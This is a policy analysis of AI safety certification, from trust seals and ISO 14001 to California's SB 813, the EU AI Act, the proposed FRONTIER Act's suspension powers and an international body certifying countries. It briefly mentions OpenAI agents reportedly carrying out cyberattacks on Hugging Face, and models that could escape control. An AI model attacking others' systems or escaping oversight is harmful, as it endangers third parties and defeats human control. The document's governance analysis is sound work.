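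TRUSTe's membership also seems to have become worse over time. Edelman had no data on sites' past behavior, so he looked at the current behavior of sites on TRUSTe's old membership lists. None of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4 percent of the 1,554 certified in January 2006. He argues that reputable early members gave the seal a good name, and worse sites could profit from it until customers noticed. The same could easily happen to an AI certificate, since the first companies to seek one may well be the careful ones.

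A competing seal, BBBOnLine, was stricter. Applicants had to follow about three dozen rules and belong to a local branch of the Better Business Bureau, an American business association that handles customer complaints. Only 3 of the 287 BBBOnLine sites in the data were untrustworthy, about 1 percent, although the sample is too small to be sure they were better than average. But the reviews were slow, and BBBOnLine had issued only 631 certificates when it closed the program to new applicants, apparently because so few sites had joined. TRUSTe, which had looser requirements, had over twice as many members.

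Research on factories is more encouraging. ISO 14001 is an international standard for how an organization manages its effects on the environment. A facility has to review its practices, plan improvements and assign responsibilities, and it normally hires an outside auditor to certify the result. *Covenants with weak swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) studied more than 3,000 American facilities that the Clean Air Act regulates as major sources of pollution, and found that certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones did. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash's related study of about 3,700 facilities, found that certification also improved compliance with government regulations.

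Both studies adjusted for the facilities' past records and for the possibility that the better-run ones had chosen to apply. These adjustments depend on assumptions that are hard to check, and other research on ISO 14001 has had mixed results. Still, the contrast with TRUSTe is striking, because ISO 14001 also has weak monitoring and penalties.

One likely reason is that earning an ISO 14001 certificate took real work. Setting up the management system and having it audited cost $25,000 to over $100,000 per facility, and an official at the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated about $1 million for large facilities. Potoski and Prakash suggest that outside audits discouraged deliberate violations, while the management system helped facilities find violations committed out of ignorance.

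The factories also had to obey the Clean Air Act, which set published limits on pollution, and the government could punish a factory that exceeded them. A voluntary certificate helped companies comply with these existing rules. A frontier developer faces no comparable limit on catastrophic risk, so a similar certificate might help it less.

### Customers, governments, insurers and investors

If a certificate is worth $50 million to a developer, the most obvious source of that value is customers, and some do seem to pay more for sellers with seals. Edelman cites research on price-comparison sites which found that merchants with seals could charge more without losing customers. This only partly helps supporters of certification, because his findings about TRUSTe suggest that customers may pay for a seal without knowing whether it means anything.

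Corporate customers have more influence because they can refuse to buy from a supplier without a certificate. Papakonstantinou and colleagues give the example of SOC 2, an auditing standard for how service companies protect their customers' data. Large buyers began asking their suppliers for SOC 2 reports, and the practice spread without any law requiring it. ISO 14001 spread partly because Ford required its suppliers to get certified. Of three plant managers Potoski and Prakash interviewed about ISO 14001, only one described it as a signal to consumers.

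The same pattern may explain why AI companies seek ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. Papakonstantinou and colleagues compared ten AI governance instruments and rated ISO/IEC 42001 as providing no market signal. Yet Anthropic and Amazon publicized their certificates, presumably because they thought someone would value them. The certificate probably matters to staff who vet suppliers at a bank, but almost not at all to a person choosing a chatbot. It is unknown how many sales either company has gained from it.

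Governments are also large customers, and they can require certificates in their purchasing rules. American federal agencies already require many of the cloud services they use, including AI services, to have security authorization under a program called FedRAMP. A single contract could make a safety certificate worthwhile. At a 20 percent profit margin, a $250 million contract earns the $50 million in the example.

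Papakonstantinou and colleagues consider government purchasing promising because public bodies' risk assessments of AI are cumbersome and follow no common format, so a certificate could save work for both buyer and seller. But among the ten instruments they examined, they found only one public trust mark with documented value in procurement, Switzerland's Digital Trust Label. Governments also tend to ask only about the product they are buying, so the certificate might not cover the developer's unreleased models.

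Insurers could charge certified developers less, or refuse to cover uncertified ones. They would have a better reason than most customers to check what a certificate means, because they lose money when the certificate is wrong. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* lists access to insurance among the incentives for voluntary verification, along with market advantage and legal clarity. Fathom, which promotes assessment by independent verification organizations (IVOs), gives no example of an insurer offering such terms.

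Like outcome standards, insurance suits frequent harms better than catastrophes, because insurers need records of past claims to set prices. Insurers also cap payouts. If the cap is $500 million and a catastrophe does $50 billion of damage, the insurer pays 1 percent of the loss and has little reason to charge for the rest.

The evidence about investors is a 2026 opinion survey of 56 people in venture capital, cited by Papakonstantinou and colleagues. In the survey, 73 percent agreed that companies with stronger responsible AI practices are likely to be more successful financially. Only 27 percent felt that they had in-house expertise on the subject, and 14 percent, about eight people, rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. Investors like these could use a trustworthy certificate, because most of them associate responsible practices with financial success but few think they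 can assess the risks well. But the survey does not show that any of them would pay more for a certified company's shares.

### Legal protection

Legislators can make a voluntary certificate valuable by giving certified developers an advantage when they are sued. The advantage in California's Senate Bill 813, from Senator Jerry McNerney, shrank from very large to small as the bill changed.

In March 2025, California's SB 813 offered developers civil immunity for harms caused by a certified AI model or application, so victims could not have won damages from them (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2025). By May, the bill offered only a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which a court would have accepted unless the victim proved otherwise (California Senate Committee on Appropriations, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2025). This was worth much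 less than immunity, because the victim in an ordinary negligence suit already has to prove carelessness.

The bill's structure then changed between January and June. The January version, which Fathom sponsored, included a state commission and IVOs (California Office of Senate Floor Analyses, *SB 813*, 2026). The June version had two kinds of standard (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2026). A minimum standard would have covered compliance with state law, and an advanced standard would have let developers show that they substantially exceeded it. AI safety groups supported the bill, and technology trade associations opposed it. In August, BSA, a software industry group, warned that California might diverge from international standards.

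The governor signed a much smaller law on September 9, 2026. The text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) includes no commission and neither kind of standard. California's Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028, to work out how auditors can apply to become IVOs and what criteria they must meet. Developers don't have to hire an IVO. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified through this process is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

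This is closer to accreditation than certification, because the state would recognize competent assessors without endorsing any AI system. The wording also refers to an audit that the auditor performed, whether or not the developer did well in it. If an audit report described a danger and the developer then ignored it, the report would presumably help the victim. Potoski and Prakash describe a similar worry among factory owners, who feared that regulators could punish them for violations that ISO 14001 audits uncovered.

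Dropping immunity made sense because immunity appeals most to the developers who deserve it least. Suppose an unsafe developer has a 10 percent chance of paying $1 billion in damages, and a safe one has a 1 percent chance. Immunity is worth $100 million to the unsafe developer and $10 million to the safe one. If applying costs $5 million, assessors would have to catch more than 95 percent of unsafe applicants to keep them away. Any that got through would no longer fear lawsuits, which may have been their main reason to be careful.

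Weak protection avoids this danger but may attract no developers. If audit evidence reduces each developer's chance of losing by a tenth, it is worth $10 million to the unsafe developer and $1 million to the safe one. The safe developer would not spend $5 million on an audit to gain $1 million. If assessors catch 60 percent of unsafe developers, the unsafe developer would not spend it either, because a 40 percent chance of passing makes its expected benefit only $4 million.

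Connecticut is trying another weak form of protection. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) creates a voluntary pilot program in which the state's Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five IVOs to assess AI models. The governor signed the act, originally House Bill 5222, on June 2, 2026 (LegiScan, *CT HB05222*, 2026). The section on the pilot takes effect on October 1, 2027, and the pilot ends on March 31, 2031. The section replaces a similar one in Senate Bill 5, from the same session (Connecticut General Assembly, bill analysis, 2026).

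An organization that wants to become an IVO must tell the department which risks it will cover, what level of each risk it considers acceptable, and how it will measure them. Two IVOs could therefore propose different limits for the same risk. An IVO must also have procedures for reassessing a model after a material change, such as a new use, and for suspending the model's verification. The commissioner can remove an IVO from the program if a model it verified causes a harm the IVO was supposed to prevent and this reveals a serious flaw in the IVO's methods.

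A developer can use its verification as evidence only when a private party sues over personal injury or property damage, and only for the risks that the verification covers. It cannot use the verification against the attorney general or a state agency. It also loses the benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the IVO or failed to make a correction that the IVO required. An IVO may also check a model for privacy harms, but the result does not help the developer in a suit that is only about privacy.

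These terms may not persuade many developers to apply. Companies can often tell a court about their outside safety tests anyway, so the right to mention a verification adds little. Connecticut should learn how much interest there is, because the law requires an evaluation that may consider industry participation. The evaluation is due by December 31, 2028, 15 months after the section takes effect. By then the department may know how many developers applied, but it is unlikely to know whether verified models cause less harm.

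### Whether buyers care enough

Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that certification can work before legislation catches up. Developers already produce much of the evidence an assessor would need, such as test results, monitoring logs and incident records, so the main task is to standardize and verify it. The paper proposes several tiers, like those of the LEED certificate for green buildings. A company with modest evidence could start at the lowest tier, and a company that does more than the minimum could prove it.

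The paper also discusses what it calls perhaps the most practical objection, that buyers may not care enough. Many choose an AI product for its price, convenience, speed or brand, and may do so even if they distrust AI companies. In a 2025 Pew survey that the paper cites, 59 percent of Americans had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, but the survey did not show that they would pay more for a safer product.

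The paper's reply is that certification should be built into procurement rules, investors' checks, insurance prices and government regulation, where a few people make decisions that affect many purchases, rather than left to individual buyers. SOC 2 shows that this can happen. But companies ask for SOC 2 to protect their own customers' data, and would suffer themselves if a supplier lost it, whereas most victims of an AI catastrophe would not be the developer's customers.

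Suppose a model has a 0.1 percent chance per year of causing $100 billion of damage, spread evenly over 300 million people. The expected damage is $100 million a year, or about 33 cents per person. A customer who knew this and cared only about their own share would pay at most 33 cents a year more for a model without the risk. If the model had a million customers, the developer could collect about $330,000 a year for preventing $100 million a year in expected damage.

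Akerlof's buyers would have paid for good cars if they could have recognized them, so better information was enough to fix the market. Better information can also get customers to pay for an AI product's accuracy, reliability or protection of their data. It isn't enough for catastrophic risk, because even perfectly informed customers would pay for only a tiny part of the benefit of reducing it. A government is an exception, since it can reasonably count the damage to its whole population when choosing a model to buy.

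Fathom similarly supports voluntary verification for harms to people and property, but considers catastrophic risks "too high to leave participation optional". Anthropic has also moved toward supporting mandatory testing. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes the company's 2024 view that outside testing would probably become a legal requirement after some years of experiment. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing of the largest models and for the power to block those that fail.

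## Certification as a legal condition of developing or selling AI

A law can give companies a much stronger reason to get certified than customers or insurers can, because a company without a certificate may lose the right to sell. But neither the European Union nor the United States requires a frontier developer to hold a certificate before it trains or releases a model, and the main bill before Congress would not require one either. These regimes rely on self-assessment, disclosure, audits and fines, so a developer's incentive to comply depends on which sanctions the authorities can impose and how likely they are to impose them.

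### Who assesses high-risk systems in Europe

The EU's AI Act treats two groups of AI systems as high-risk. One is AI that forms part of a product that already needs an outside check under EU safety law, such as an elevator or a medical device. The other is AI used for listed purposes in eight areas, including hiring, education, credit scoring, policing and biometrics (identifying or classifying people by their physical features). The company that puts the system on the market, called the provider, must have it assessed before selling it.

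In seven of the eight areas, providers check their own quality management, technical documentation and development process against the Act, with no outside body involved. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants can therefore approve its own software. A provider that documents its reasons can also conclude that a system in one of these areas isn't high-risk, for instance because the system only performs a narrow procedural task.

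In the eighth area, biometrics, providers may assess themselves only if they have fully applied the relevant European standards or the European Commission's substitute specifications. Otherwise they need a notified body, an assessor that a national government has designated. The notified body examines the provider's quality management and documentation, and may ask for training data or run its own tests. A system that passes gets a certificate that lasts at most four years, but it needs a new assessment if it is substantially modified. Products such as medical devices keep their existing procedure, so the notified body that examines the device also examines its AI.

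The relevant standards are harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. They take legal effect when the Commission lists them in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, so authorities must assume its system meets the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. For example, the Act requires "an appropriate level of accuracy". If a harmonised standard names a test and a pass mark, a provider can show that its system passed instead of having to argue that, say, 94 percent accuracy is appropriate.

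After the assessment, the provider signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark, which allows it to sell the system throughout the EU. The mark is the provider's own statement that its product complies with EU law, although people often mistake it for a certificate. By contrast, the UL mark on a smoke alarm means that UL Solutions tested the design. If a notified body took part in the assessment, its identification number appears next to the CE mark, but most high-risk AI systems from the list of uses will have no number.

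None of this applies yet. The rules for the listed uses were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but standards were late, and the EU postponed the rules until December 2, 2027, through amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The rules for AI in regulated products now take effect on August 2, 2028. Most systems already on the market when their rules take effect will need no assessment unless their design changes significantly, which gives providers a reason to launch early.

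### General-purpose models in Europe

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, and these already apply. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. The developer of such a model must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The developer does not need a certificate, a CE mark or anyone's permission to release the model.

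Since August 2, 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and test a model itself or appoint experts to do so. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover and order it to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. This supervision takes place after release, and a developer that hears nothing from the AI Office can keep selling its model.

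A developer could gain a presumption of conformity only by following a harmonised standard, not by signing the Code of Practice. The Code does ask signatories to have independent outsiders evaluate their most capable models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The second exception could matter a good deal while qualified evaluators are scarce.

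A hiring tool built on a frontier model falls under both sets of rules. The company that sells the tool must assess it, usually on its own, and the AI Office supervises the model's developer. Neither company has to show an outside assessor that the model and the tool are safe together.

### Disclosure in California, audits in Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They must also publish a report with each new model and submit risk summaries to the state for models they use internally. The law protects employees who report dangers, but it does not require an outside audit, so a developer can rely entirely on its own tests as long as it describes them truthfully.

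Outsiders can notice a missing report, as the Midas Project's complaint about OpenAI shows. But if a developer ran a test badly and published an assessment of it, the public would probably learn about the bad testing only from an employee.

In May 2026, Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315, a bill that adds an outside audit. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes it as a measure to increase transparency and accountability in the largest models. An auditor can compare what a company publishes with its internal records, which the public cannot do.

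### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would combine disclosure, audits and a federal power to suspend models. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, developed it from a broader draft called the Great American AI Act. The bill would apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold, and would put them in three tiers. Developers in the higher tiers would also have all the duties of the lower ones.

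| Tier | Revenue and AI spending over the past three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report with each new model, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Register, publish and follow a safety framework, and have a yearly compliance audit |
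| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Hire a licensed IVO for continuous assessment |

A developer has to meet both the revenue and the spending threshold. A company that spent $20 billion on training but sold almost nothing would stay in the lowest tier, with no duty to have a framework, an audit or an IVO, even though its models could be stolen or escape control. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. If better methods made dangerous models possible with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

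The yearly audit checks whether a large developer has followed its own framework. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and its fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" and describes any material deviations. Since the bill also makes it illegal for a developer to break its own framework, developers might promise as little as possible. The Commerce Department would limit this by setting minimum requirements for frameworks. For very large developers, the IVO would also judge whether the framework is adequate.

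The IVO reports at least every six months, to the government and the developer at the same time. Suppose it delivers a report on March 1 that finds weak monitoring of AI agents and recommends a fix. The developer has until March 15 to describe what it has done or intends to do. The IVO then has seven days to give its opinion on whether this is enough, and by March 31 the developer must send that opinion to the government and publish a redacted copy of the original report. If a change between reports invalidates an earlier favorable finding, the IVO has seven days to report it.

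The bill doesn't specify what happens if the IVO considers the developer's response inadequate. Its list of punishable violations includes failing to hire an IVO, denying it access, failing to respond to it and misleading the government about the response. It doesn't include having an unsafe model or declining to make a recommended fix. A large developer must register before it develops or operates a frontier model, but it doesn't have to pass an assessment first. The IVO doesn't have to see a model before release, so a developer could launch one between reports.

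A stronger procedure begins if the IVO decides that a model's failings pose an "imminent catastrophic risk". The IVO then has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who can issue an emergency order against the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. The Secretary can follow it with a 90-day final order, renewable as often as the facts justify. The order also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs.

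How often the Secretary could use this power depends on how "imminent" is interpreted. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of mass casualties or very large damage. Read literally, this covers a present risk even if the catastrophe itself is not near. A model that could help somebody make a nerve agent next year poses a risk today, so the Secretary could suspend it now. A court might well adopt a narrower reading, since the literal one makes "imminent" almost redundant.

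*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, calls the proposal "a visibility bill at heart", though one with a strong enforcement power. That description seems right, because the routine parts of the bill would give the government a lot of information about the largest developers, and only the emergency power would let it stop one.

### Where the bill stands

The sponsors introduced the bill on July 23, 2026, and the House sent it to two committees the same day. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no further action as of early September. Other AI bills moved a little further, but *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none had reached the House floor.

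The day before, ten House members, including Trahan and Obernolte, had urged House leaders to act. Their letter, published in *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), followed cyberattacks by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The members called such incidents "warning shots". On November 19, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The duties and penalties in the July text may therefore change. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends on January 3, 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

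In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) argues that voters backed AI guardrails in the midterm elections and that Democrats can't wait until 2028 to deliver them. Even if the bill passed quickly, IVO assessments would be a long way off, because very large developers would have a year to hire an IVO after the government licensed the first one able to take on a client. If the bill passed in the spring of 2027 and the first such license followed a year later, developers would have until the spring of 2029 to hire one. If no suitable organization applied for a license, the duty to hire an IVO would never take effect.

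Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that the government should do the first assessments itself, because no independent private market for this work exists yet, and gradually hand them over to approved private assessors. Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of one developer's policy blueprint, adds that there are only about five frontier labs, and that government assessment at this scale could be faster and more independent. The government would still need to hire the experts, who can earn far more at the companies they would be assessing.

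### Fines and suspended models

The bill's ordinary fine is at most $1 million per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts as a separate violation. One violation that lasted all year would cost up to $365 million. Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion, so that maximum would be about 0.7 percent of it.

The fine alone might not persuade a developer to comply. Suppose a developer refuses to let an IVO see certain records because it expects the IVO to discover a problem that would cost $1 billion a year to fix. Even if the government always imposed the maximum fine, the developer would save $635 million a year by refusing. Several violations at once would cost it more, and a court could order it to hand over the records.

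The maximum European fine of 3 percent would be about $1.5 billion for a company of OpenAI's size. At that level, the same $1 billion fix would be worthwhile if the developer thought its chance of being fined in full each year was more than two-thirds. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, or about ten minutes of OpenAI's revenue.

Suspension would cost a developer much more than fines. OpenAI takes in about $137 million a day. If one model accounted for half of that, a 45-day provisional order would cost about $3.1 billion in revenue, and a 90-day final order another $6.2 billion. Together, the two orders would cost about 25 times as much as a year of fines for one violation. The loss could be smaller, since some customers would switch to OpenAI's older models and the company would spend less on computing. It could also be larger if customers left for good.

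With $9.3 billion at stake, a developer would make the $1 billion fix if ignoring the problem raised its yearly chance of such a suspension by more than about 11 percentage points. The developer might not feel very threatened by a Secretary of Commerce who had never used the power and who had to justify taking a popular product away from millions of people. It could also expect the government to hesitate if the model were important to the economy or the military.

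The fine for defying an emergency order is up to $10 million a day, less than the $68 million a day the suspended model would earn in this example. The drafters seem to have anticipated this problem, since anyone who willfully violates an order could also go to prison for up to ten years, a penalty that executives can't pass on to shareholders.

Smaller companies face the same maximum fines. A developer that barely qualifies as large might have annual revenue of $17 million, and a year of daily fines at the maximum rate would come to more than 20 times that. Prosecutors could ask for less and courts could impose less, but the bill doesn't tie the maximum to a company's size as the AI Act does.

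### Who could stop a model

Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO can report a dangerous model, but only the Secretary of Commerce can order it stopped. The developer can ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. The bill also makes these orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because it poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

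That clause could conflict with the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran that would require developers of the most advanced systems to be able to slow down, suspend or shut down their models. According to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action in consultation with the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence. If Congress passed both bills as they stand, a developer could challenge a Homeland Security order on the ground that only Commerce may issue one.

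Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the government to be able to intervene earlier. In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", published in November 2026, he proposed legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the labs, and let the government block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

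OpenAI's leaders proposed common limits the same month but have not named anyone who could enforce them. A developer's rivals would apparently have no power to hold back its model if they thought its safeguards were inadequate, although a government could turn the agreed limits into law.

A law that requires approval works very differently from one that only allows a veto. Suppose an assessor examines a new model for a month and can't tell whether it would help an amateur make a biological weapon. If the developer needs approval, the model stays in the lab until somebody produces better evidence, whereas if the government only has a veto, the model goes on sale unless an official can show that it is dangerous. The July bill and the European rules for general-purpose models both rely on a veto.

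Approval would suit a cautious government, but it has drawbacks. If assessors took three months over each model and approved none they were unsure about, they might keep useful models off the market for years, since tests rarely establish what a model could do in every situation. A developer could also avoid approval by keeping its best models for internal use, unless the law covered those too. Amodei's proposed power to block training would cover them, as would the Secretary's emergency orders.

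### Regulatory capture and smaller firms

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The phrase usually means that a regulator has come to serve the companies it is supposed to control. Critics of AI regulation also use it when they suspect that big companies ask for rules because their smaller rivals can't afford to follow them.

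The economic reasoning behind this suspicion is sound. Much of the cost of an assessment doesn't depend on the size of the company. If that fixed cost were $20 million a year, it would take 0.04 percent of revenue at a company with $50 billion in annual revenue and 20 percent at one with $100 million. Large developers also have more staff to help draft standards, and may get their existing practices written into them.

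Supporters reply that the costly duties apply only to the largest companies. Obernolte said the bill "focuses oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. A company needs an IVO only after it has earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI within three years. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations is also expensive. On Nvidia's H100 chips, running at a typical 40 percent of their top speed, it would take about 70 million chip-hours, or $140 million at $2 an hour. Newer chips lower the cost, but a company that can pay for such a training run can also afford to write a report about the model.

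But some small companies might fall under the bill without a training run of this size. When a developer modifies an existing model, the computing used to train the original also counts toward the threshold. On one reading, a startup that downloads a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and spends $50,000 adapting it has produced a new frontier model. It would then have to publish reports and report incidents, or face fines of up to $1 million a day. Congress could fix this by counting only the computing that a company uses itself, perhaps with an exception for modifications that remove safeguards.

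Amodei's plan would also restrict Anthropic. A wait of 60 to 90 days between models would delay whichever company is ahead, and a foreign rival outside the law's reach could use the time to catch up. Regulatory capture therefore doesn't fully explain why a leading developer would propose the plan. A selfish motive also doesn't make a rule bad. For example, a requirement to protect model weights from theft might benefit Anthropic because it already spends heavily on security, but still be worth imposing on every developer whose model could do serious harm.

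The objection has more force where federal law would replace state law. The July bill would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for catastrophic risk disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the California and Illinois measures. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether laws already in force would survive. The June draft raised a similar doubt. The Washington Examiner said it would not override state frontier laws, but DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that it could.

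Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project told the Washington Examiner that the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but judged it harmful on balance because it displaced so much state law. The July bill displaces less state law, and some critics changed their minds. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, praised the bill's "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions" in a collection of endorsements from Trahan's office, reproduced by Capitol Releases.

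Others remain opposed. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects to the remaining limits on states and to the lack of any channel for whistleblowers to report violations. Such a channel would place little burden on developers and would help uncover the violations that audits are most likely to miss, such as an unfavorable test result that nobody showed the auditor.

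## Why a country would seek certification

A national AI safety law reaches only the developers that its government can fine or shut down. If a developer in a country without such a law releases a dangerous model, people everywhere can download it, and a pathogen designed with its help can spread to other countries. Supporters of jurisdictional certification want it to give that country a reason to pass a safety law and enforce it.

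Certification would require a government to pay inspectors, and it could lead developers in the country to release models later or threaten to move abroad. To outweigh these drawbacks, the most detailed proposal would have certified countries refuse goods from uncertified ones.

### An organization that certifies countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that governments found an International AI Organization (IAIO). Its members would agree on minimum standards for how countries regulate frontier AI. The IAIO would examine each applicant's laws, check whether its regulators can enforce them, and certify the countries that pass. It would cover only civilian AI, not systems that states build for sensitive purposes such as defense and intelligence.

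In one version of the standard, a country would have to license frontier models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, the companies that train them, and data centers with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Data centers could not rent computing power to unlicensed companies. Both thresholds were examples and were expected to change. A training run of 10²⁴ operations now costs about $1.4 million, so the rule would cover many startups.

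The certificate gets its value from the members' trade laws. Each member would refuse imports whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified country. For example, if a Belgian carmaker designed its brakes with a model from an uncertified country, other members would refuse the cars, assuming customs officers could find out. The carmaker would have good reason to switch to a certified country's model. Members could also refuse to sell chips and models to uncertified countries.

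The paper suggests making certification conditional on imposing these trade bans. A country that punishes another usually loses some trade, so each government hopes the others will do it. Under this rule, a government that kept buying from uncertified countries would lose its own certificate. According to the paper, such an agreement would probably be harder to launch than one that leaves enforcement to each member.

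### Why countries and not companies

An inspector who examines a frontier developer closely enough to judge its safety will probably learn how it trains its models. Governments would worry that rivals were using international inspectors to steal secrets, as some countries are believed to have done through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Under the proposal, American officials would inspect American developers, and the IAIO would examine how well those officials do their job.

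National governments can also act faster. A regulator can withdraw a license within days, whereas the IAEA refers violations to the UN Security Council, where five countries have a veto. Trager and colleagues consider that process too slow and too political for AI.

Certifying countries also helps discourage governments from relaxing their rules to help their developers, which may lead other governments to do the same. A government would have reason to hesitate if its whole industry could lose access to foreign markets. Certifying a single careful company would not have this effect. Each government could still choose its own methods, as long as they met the minimum standard.

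The arrangement depends heavily on the honesty of national regulators. A government could pass excellent laws and then overlook violations by its most important company. Under the proposal, the IAIO would therefore assess whether a country's system achieves defined results, as well as whether the right laws exist.

### When joining pays

A country deciding whether to join has to compare two losses. If it stays out, it loses exports to the members. If it joins, it pays for compliance and gives up AI from the countries that remain outside. Let *N* be the number of foreign markets, all the same size, and *n* the number that already belong. Let *X* be the yearly value to the country of its AI-related exports to one market, *M* the value of the AI it imports from one market, and *C* the yearly cost of compliance. On trade alone, joining pays if

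*n* × *X* > *C* + (*N* − *n*) × *M*.

Suppose there are ten foreign markets, exports to each are worth $1 billion a year, imports from each are worth $400 million, and compliance costs $1 billion.

| Markets that already belong | Yearly loss from staying out | Yearly loss from joining | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $5.0 billion | Stay out |
| 2 | $2 billion | $4.2 billion | Stay out |
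| 3 | $3 billion | $3.8 billion | Stay out |
| 4 | $4 billion | $3.4 billion | Join |
| 7 | $7 billion | $2.2 billion | Join |
| 10 | $10 billion | $1.0 billion | Join |

Joining becomes worthwhile for the country once four of the ten markets are members. If members also refused to sell their AI to outsiders, three would be enough. The members' share of the country's exports matters more than their number, since one market that bought 40 percent would have the same effect as four that bought 10 percent each.

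The first members would be in a much worse position. If five countries founded the IAIO together, each would lose $3.4 billion a year compared with a world without it. A sixth country would then find it cheaper to join than to stay out, and so would every country after it. As more countries joined, each founder's loss would shrink, but only to the $1 billion cost of compliance. The trade bans make it expensive to stay outside, but they never make members richer than they were before the scheme.

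The founders therefore need another reason to begin, and safety could be one. If all eleven countries in the example joined, compliance would cost them $11 billion a year. Suppose the catastrophe they fear would cause $10 trillion of damage, roughly as much as a severe pandemic might. They would recover the cost if the scheme reduced the yearly chance of that catastrophe by 0.11 percentage points. Nobody can measure such a small change, but a government could reasonably believe that the scheme would achieve it.

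In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest that a few major players could start the regime and let their trade policies draw in the rest. The founders could reduce their risk by delaying the trade bans until enough countries had joined. Shipping treaties often include such a delay. The main treaty against pollution from ships, for instance, could take effect only after 15 countries with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage had accepted it.

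A small club would be fragile. If one of the five founders left before anyone else joined, each of the remaining four would have only three other members to trade with and would do better to leave too. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the departure of a few key markets could lead to further departures.

### Airlines and the American market

The IAIO is modeled partly on the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency that audits how well governments oversee their airlines, airports and air traffic control. ICAO publishes each country's level of compliance but cannot ground a plane. National regulators enforce its standards. China, for example, accepts foreign pilots' licenses only if they were issued under requirements that meet ICAO's minimum standards.

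The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses for itself whether a country's regulator meets ICAO standards. If the regulator fails, the country's airlines can keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add new ones. After the FAA downgraded Mexico in May 2021, American airlines could still expand in Mexico, but Mexican airlines could not expand in the United States. Mexico changed its aviation laws and regained the higher rating in September 2023.

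Mexico's experience supports the idea that access to one very large market can get a government to improve its oversight. The evidence that ICAO's whole system prevents accidents is weaker. Trager and colleagues report that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when governments founded ICAO, to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. But aircraft, radar and weather forecasting also improved enormously over that period, so the comparison doesn't show how much ICAO contributed.

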